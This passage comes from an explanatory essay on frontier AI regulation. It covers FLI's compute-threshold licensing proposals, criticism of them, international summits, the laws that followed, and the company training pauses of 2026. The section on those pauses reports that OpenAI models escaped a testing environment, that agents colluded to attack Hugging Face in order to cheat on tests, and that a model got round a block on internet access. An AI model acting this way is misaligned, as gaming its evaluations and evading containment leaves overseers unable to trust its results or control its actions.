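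FLI had foreseen the problem and built two answers into the Safety Standards Policy. The more important one is a capability trigger, which puts a model in level 3, however little compute went into it, if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse or has even low-level autonomy. Many of the Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP would probably have qualified. But level 3 requires approval of the safety plan before training, and a company often learns what a model can do only after training it. As methods improve, more companies would reach level 3 without having asked for permission, and regulators would have to catch the danger before release.

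FLI also answered that the compute triggers could be lowered as algorithms improved. It gave this task to the proposed international agency, which did not exist, and did not say who would do it in the meantime. FLI later put more weight on capabilities. In its 2024 response to a Senate plan for AI legislation, it asked for a "capabilities-based oversight framework" with audits and licences for the most advanced systems.

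Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Efficiency gains could not undermine this measure as easily as a compute threshold. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought it "much better than just compute" for this reason. But Kaplan notes that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A regulator who relied on loss alone would miss part of what makes a model dangerous.

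### Objections to licensing

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licences would make AI more dangerous by concentrating it in a few hands. He was criticising *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by other researchers, but the Future of Life Institute wanted similar rules and linked to that paper in its summit recommendations.

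Howard argues that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose tool, just as nobody can build a computer that is impossible to misuse. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore give the public only a restricted service instead of the full model. In his view, the few companies with full access then gain a huge advantage, which grows as they use their models to build better ones. Everyone else who wants power has a reason to steal a model, spend perhaps $100 million on training one, or get a job on the licensing board. Howard would instead regulate high-risk uses and make developers disclose how they built their models.

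FLI's levels partly meet this objection. Most small developers would have no duties or would only have to register and pass an audit, and a company able to spend $100 million could apply for a licence like any other. But FLI had no good answer on open release. Tegmark wanted regulators to limit the publication of weights as a condition of a licence, so the most powerful models would probably stay inside a few companies, as Howard feared. The case for that limit depends on whether a stolen or freely copied model is more dangerous than a company with a monopoly.

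Howard also argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model cannot cause harm until someone uses it. The reported escape of two OpenAI models during testing in 2026 seems to weaken that argument. Testing is a kind of use, but it happens before release, so a rule that covered only products would have applied too late.

Howard's argument about enforcement was stronger. Gamers own the same kind of chips that AI companies use, and volunteers could pool them over the internet. In the worked example, they would need 200,000 gaming chips, each a tenth as fast, running nonstop for 145 days, and slow home connections would make the task harder. Howard admitted that organising this would be difficult. But each gain in efficiency makes it easier, and a government that wanted to prevent it would eventually have to monitor people's personal computers.

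Sacks warned that lowering the cutoff to 10²⁵ FLOP could burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an edge. McCandlish, responding to a different worry, said the change might affect Anthropic more than most developers because its efficient methods have kept many of its models under the higher threshold. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, but a large company can still afford compliance staff more easily than a small one.

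Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, feared the opposite, that licences would be too easy on companies. She predicted that licensing proposals made to the US Senate would lead to a "superficial checkbox exercise" in which companies obtain a licence, carry on as before and face no real liability when their systems go wrong. The September statement was open to this criticism because its short list of demands left out liability, but FLI's fuller papers included it. The Safety Standards Policy would make developers of all systems above level 1 liable for harm, even if someone had stolen the model or built another one from it. This would give companies a reason to care about safety after getting a licence, provided victims could prove what caused the harm.

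Tegmark answered the common complaint that rules hold back innovation by arguing that accidents do more damage. He told the senators that after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the United States authorised no new nuclear plants for more than 30 years. Better oversight could probably have prevented the accident and saved the industry. The example also supports his opponents' case, though, because by his own account the rules written afterwards were partly what made new plants too expensive to build.

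Some campaigners wanted more than FLI did. PauseAI, which began in May 2023, calls for an international halt to the most advanced AI development until someone proves it safe, according to Longterm Wiki's *Pause AI*. In October 2023, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil) proposed a worldwide cap on the compute anyone may use to train a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), co-written by PauseAI's Joep Meindertsma, sets out a design for a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop dangerous training by cutting off access to chips.

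A cap is simpler than a licence because no official has to judge whether a safety plan is good enough, and a company cannot win an exemption by lobbying. But a cap depends even more heavily on compute as a measure of danger, so efficiency gains would weaken it faster than FLI's levels, which also have capability triggers. FLI argued that thresholds would let people keep the benefits of commercial AI, such as better medical diagnosis, while regulators held back only the attempt to build AI that replaces human workers altogether. FLI has since moved closer to its stricter allies. In 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The statement had more than 134,000 signatures by 2026.

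## What companies and governments did next

FLI's September statement rested on the claims that AI companies would not stop voluntarily and that governments could make them stop. No company has halted training for the six months that the pause letter requested, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training for shorter periods. Governments have made companies publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents. No law in the European Union or the United States requires a licence to train or release a powerful model.

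### The companies in 2023

The best-known models released during the six months were generally weaker than GPT-4, so the pause would not have covered them. Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July 2023, and Meta released Llama 2 a week later. Meta reported that its largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so this model took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, roughly 25 times as many.

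Google is the clearest example of a company that continued the work FLI wanted stopped. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced on 10 May 2023 that Google's next model, Gemini, was "still in training". When Google launched Gemini that December, it reported that the largest version beat the previous best results, many of them GPT-4's, on 30 of 32 standard tests. Google did not publish the dates of the training run. TechCrunch reported in April that Anthropic had told investors it wanted to build a model ten times as capable as any then available, and in July Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter, announced a new AI company, xAI.

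OpenAI's conduct is harder to judge. On 13 April 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at MIT that an early version of the letter wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said, according to The Verge. If that was true, OpenAI may have trained nothing more powerful than GPT-4 between March and September.

Altman's statement fell short of the pause FLI had asked for. It covered only OpenAI and one model, GPT-5, and he did not say how long OpenAI would hold off or how anyone could check. He told the same audience that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4, and that these raised safety issues the letter had left out. In November he told the Financial Times that work on GPT-5 had begun.

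Two days before FLI issued its September statement, Anthropic went further than Altman by promising, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. Aguirre's charge that companies were "unable or unwilling" to say when they might slow down was therefore already out of date for Anthropic. But no law required the company to keep its promise, and in February 2026 Time reported that Anthropic had dropped it, partly because it saw little use in stopping alone while competitors went ahead.

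### The slowdowns of 2026

In June, Anthropic returned to the idea of a pause, this time one that all developers would join. In a report quoted in *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (Pigman, 2026), the company wrote that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped. *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) treated this as a repeat of the 2023 letter and objected that three years had passed, humans were still around, and American unemployment was only 4.3%. Those facts count against anyone who predicted disaster by 2026, but they are weaker evidence about later systems, and the first serious incident came within weeks.

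In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a testing environment. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that one agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) worked with others to attack Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, to try to cheat on its tests. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the employees' letter that followed had passed 1,200 signatures by 29 July. The letter did not ask for an immediate halt.

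The companies then made three stops of their own.

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its Astra models | Two weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | 11 days |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI attributed the August stop to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that Astra might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety rules. It also put later training plans on hold. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources to safety.

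On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Later that month OpenAI stopped training again because an internal model had got round a block on internet access. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". The stop lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI restarted on 1 October with no internet access for models in training. Three weeks later two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported several new weaknesses in its internal systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

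Anthropic's delay was the longest. On 30 November, Amodei announced in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. He wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. In a passage reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) adds that he will extend the delay if safety has not improved enough by January.

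Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, think the delay will achieve much less than its length suggests. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days in the group's model, though he considers that figure slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and its staff can presumably use what they learn once pretraining begins.

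Lifland expected more from another of Amodei's measures. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each leading model before using it for research on more capable ones. Using its model, the group estimates that if the company did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a law that would set the wait at 60 to 90 days. The group estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

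Aguirre's statement that the companies "have not paused" was accurate when he wrote it in March 2024, but it is now too broad, because two of them have stopped training their most advanced models for a time. None of these stops meets the terms of the pause letter, because each company acted alone and the longest stop has so far lasted less than a quarter of the six months the letter asked for. Amodei still rejects the wider idea, writing that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". On the day his essay was published, OpenAI came closer to the letter's plan for shared rules. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, though nobody has yet agreed on the limits.

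The stops also fit the argument that no company can pause alone for long. A company that leads by a few months can stop for a few weeks and still be ahead. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have feared that stopping would hurt the company. However, the stock had been trading for only 11 days, and other news may have moved it.

The Future of Life Institute's monthly newsletter of 5 November, its last before Anthropic's delay, led with Anthropic's stock market listing. Aguirre had complained in 2024 that careful companies slow down only once the danger is obvious. That describes OpenAI's two stops well, since both followed incidents. It fits Anthropic's delay less well, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

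### Bletchley and the later summits

The 28 countries at the Bletchley summit and the European Union agreed with the Future of Life Institute (FLI) about the danger of advanced AI, but left most of its proposals out of their joint declaration. The Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023 recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", which is close to the opening of the draft in FLI's summit paper.

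| What FLI asked for | What the Bletchley Declaration contains |
|---|---|
| Meetings every six months | A plan to meet again in 2024 |
| More public money for safety research | Support for an international research network, with no sum |
| Compulsory independent audits before release | A statement that developers bear a strong responsibility for safety, including testing |
| Monitoring of large holdings of computing power | Nothing |
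| Limits on open release of dangerous models | Nothing |
| A working group to design a global agency | Nothing |
| China's participation | China attended and signed |

FLI got more of what it wanted outside the declaration. Just before the summit, at the British government's request, six companies published the safety plans FLI had wanted to see. On the summit's second day, several governments and companies agreed that state bodies should help test new models before and after release. China did not join that agreement, and the companies took part voluntarily.

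More than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, told Sunak in a letter on the eve of the summit that it had "marginalised" the communities and workers most affected by AI. They called the summit a missed opportunity, saying that large technology companies dominated the guest list and that the agenda centred on speculative dangers. FLI, by contrast, was invited. It had also advised the hosts to balance companies with independent experts, but its work on extreme risks was much closer to the official agenda than the unions' concerns were.

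Before the third summit, in Paris, Future of Life Institute's *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025) found "meaningful steps forward" since Bletchley. The second summit was held in Seoul in May 2024, six months after the first, the interval FLI had suggested. Sixteen companies there signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to set limits on risk and not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep within those limits. On paper, this answers the question FLI asked companies in September 2023 about what would make them pause, but each company sets its own limits. FLI also counted as progress a network of national safety institutes, which first met in November 2024, and an international scientific report on AI safety backed by 30 countries.

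For the Paris summit, FLI asked governments to turn the Seoul promises into law, have outsiders verify the companies' systems, and set a regular timetable for summits. It also wanted "red lines" against AI that copies or improves itself without human control, seeks power, deceives people, carries out cyberattacks or helps to develop weapons. It advised the United States to "closely monitor compliance" with voluntary commitments, in nearly the same words it had used in 2023.

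The Paris summit of February 2025 adopted none of the red lines. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration, which China signed. A year later more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi, but its commitments were voluntary and mainly concerned access to AI and its economic benefits. The gap between summits had grown from six months to nine and then to twelve. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI, but no global agency has the power to enforce safety standards.

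### What became law

Of the registration, audits and licences that FLI wanted, legislators have enacted parts of the first two.

| Measure | Applies to | Independent audit | Licence | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, for the strictest model rules | Not required by the Act itself | No | In force, with some other duties postponed |
| US executive order, October 2023 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | No | No | Revoked in January 2025 |
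| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | No | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | No | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies that signed | Yes, by auditors the companies hire | No | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December |

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 came closest to the register FLI wanted. It required companies to tell the government when they planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share their safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. The order rested on presidential power alone, so President Trump was able to revoke it on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. By early June 2026 he had signed an order for evaluating leading models and giving the government early access to them,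 but Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes that scheme as voluntary.

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, is more durable. A company whose model takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and the Commission can extend the rules to equally capable models trained with less computation. The company must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The company does not need permission to train or release the model, but it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue for breaking the rules. Outside evaluation is part of a voluntary code of practice, which Meta has refused to sign. FLI campaigned for the Act to cover general-purpose models and claims that it does so "thanks in large part" to its own and its allies' efforts, though FLI is not a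 neutral judge of its own influence.

In July 2026 the EU postponed another part of the AI Act, the duties on high-risk uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring. These duties will now begin in December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). The rules for the most powerful models are separate and had already begun to apply, but the postponed part contains the conformity assessments that FLI used as its example in April 2023.

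In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed law that would have helped people harmed by AI sue for damages. But a revised EU product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes software producers strictly liable for injuries and some other harm from defective products. This is close to what FLI wanted, though victims must still show that the product was defective.

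Aguirre had hoped for US legislation in 2024, but Congress has passed no comparable law. California nearly enacted compulsory audits that year through SB 1047, a bill FLI supported. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a test based on a model's size and cost could overlook dangerous smaller models. In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. If Kaplan's figures for training compute are right, most of the 2026 Claude models fall below the threshold in both states.

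The federal government returned to audits in the autumn of 2026. Trump had blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers of AI, but on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters (December 2026), in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", reported that the companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check. The companies have promised to meet the deadline, but no law requires them to.

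Amodei now wants Congress to go much further. His November essay calls for compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for independent evaluators inside the companies. He would also let the government block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. FLI asked for much of this in 2023. The remaining difference is that a company that needs a licence must wait for approval, whereas under Amodei's plan it may proceed unless the government stops it.

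### From a pause to a prohibition

FLI's demands had meanwhile become stricter. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. Early signatories included Bengio, Wozniak, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. In a poll FLI published with the statement, 64% of American adults said that superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built.

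Unlike the pause letter, the 2025 statement sets no time limit. It would let most AI development continue but prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists and the public accept it. This avoids the complaint that six months was an arbitrary length, but someone would have to decide when a company is building superintelligence and when enough scientists agree.

Amodei and FLI also place the burden of proof differently. Amodei wrote that he believes people can build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". FLI wants developers to hold back until there is broad agreement that they can do it safely. Lifland is closer to FLI. He expects the work of making superintelligence safe to take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If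 China refused and kept racing, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.
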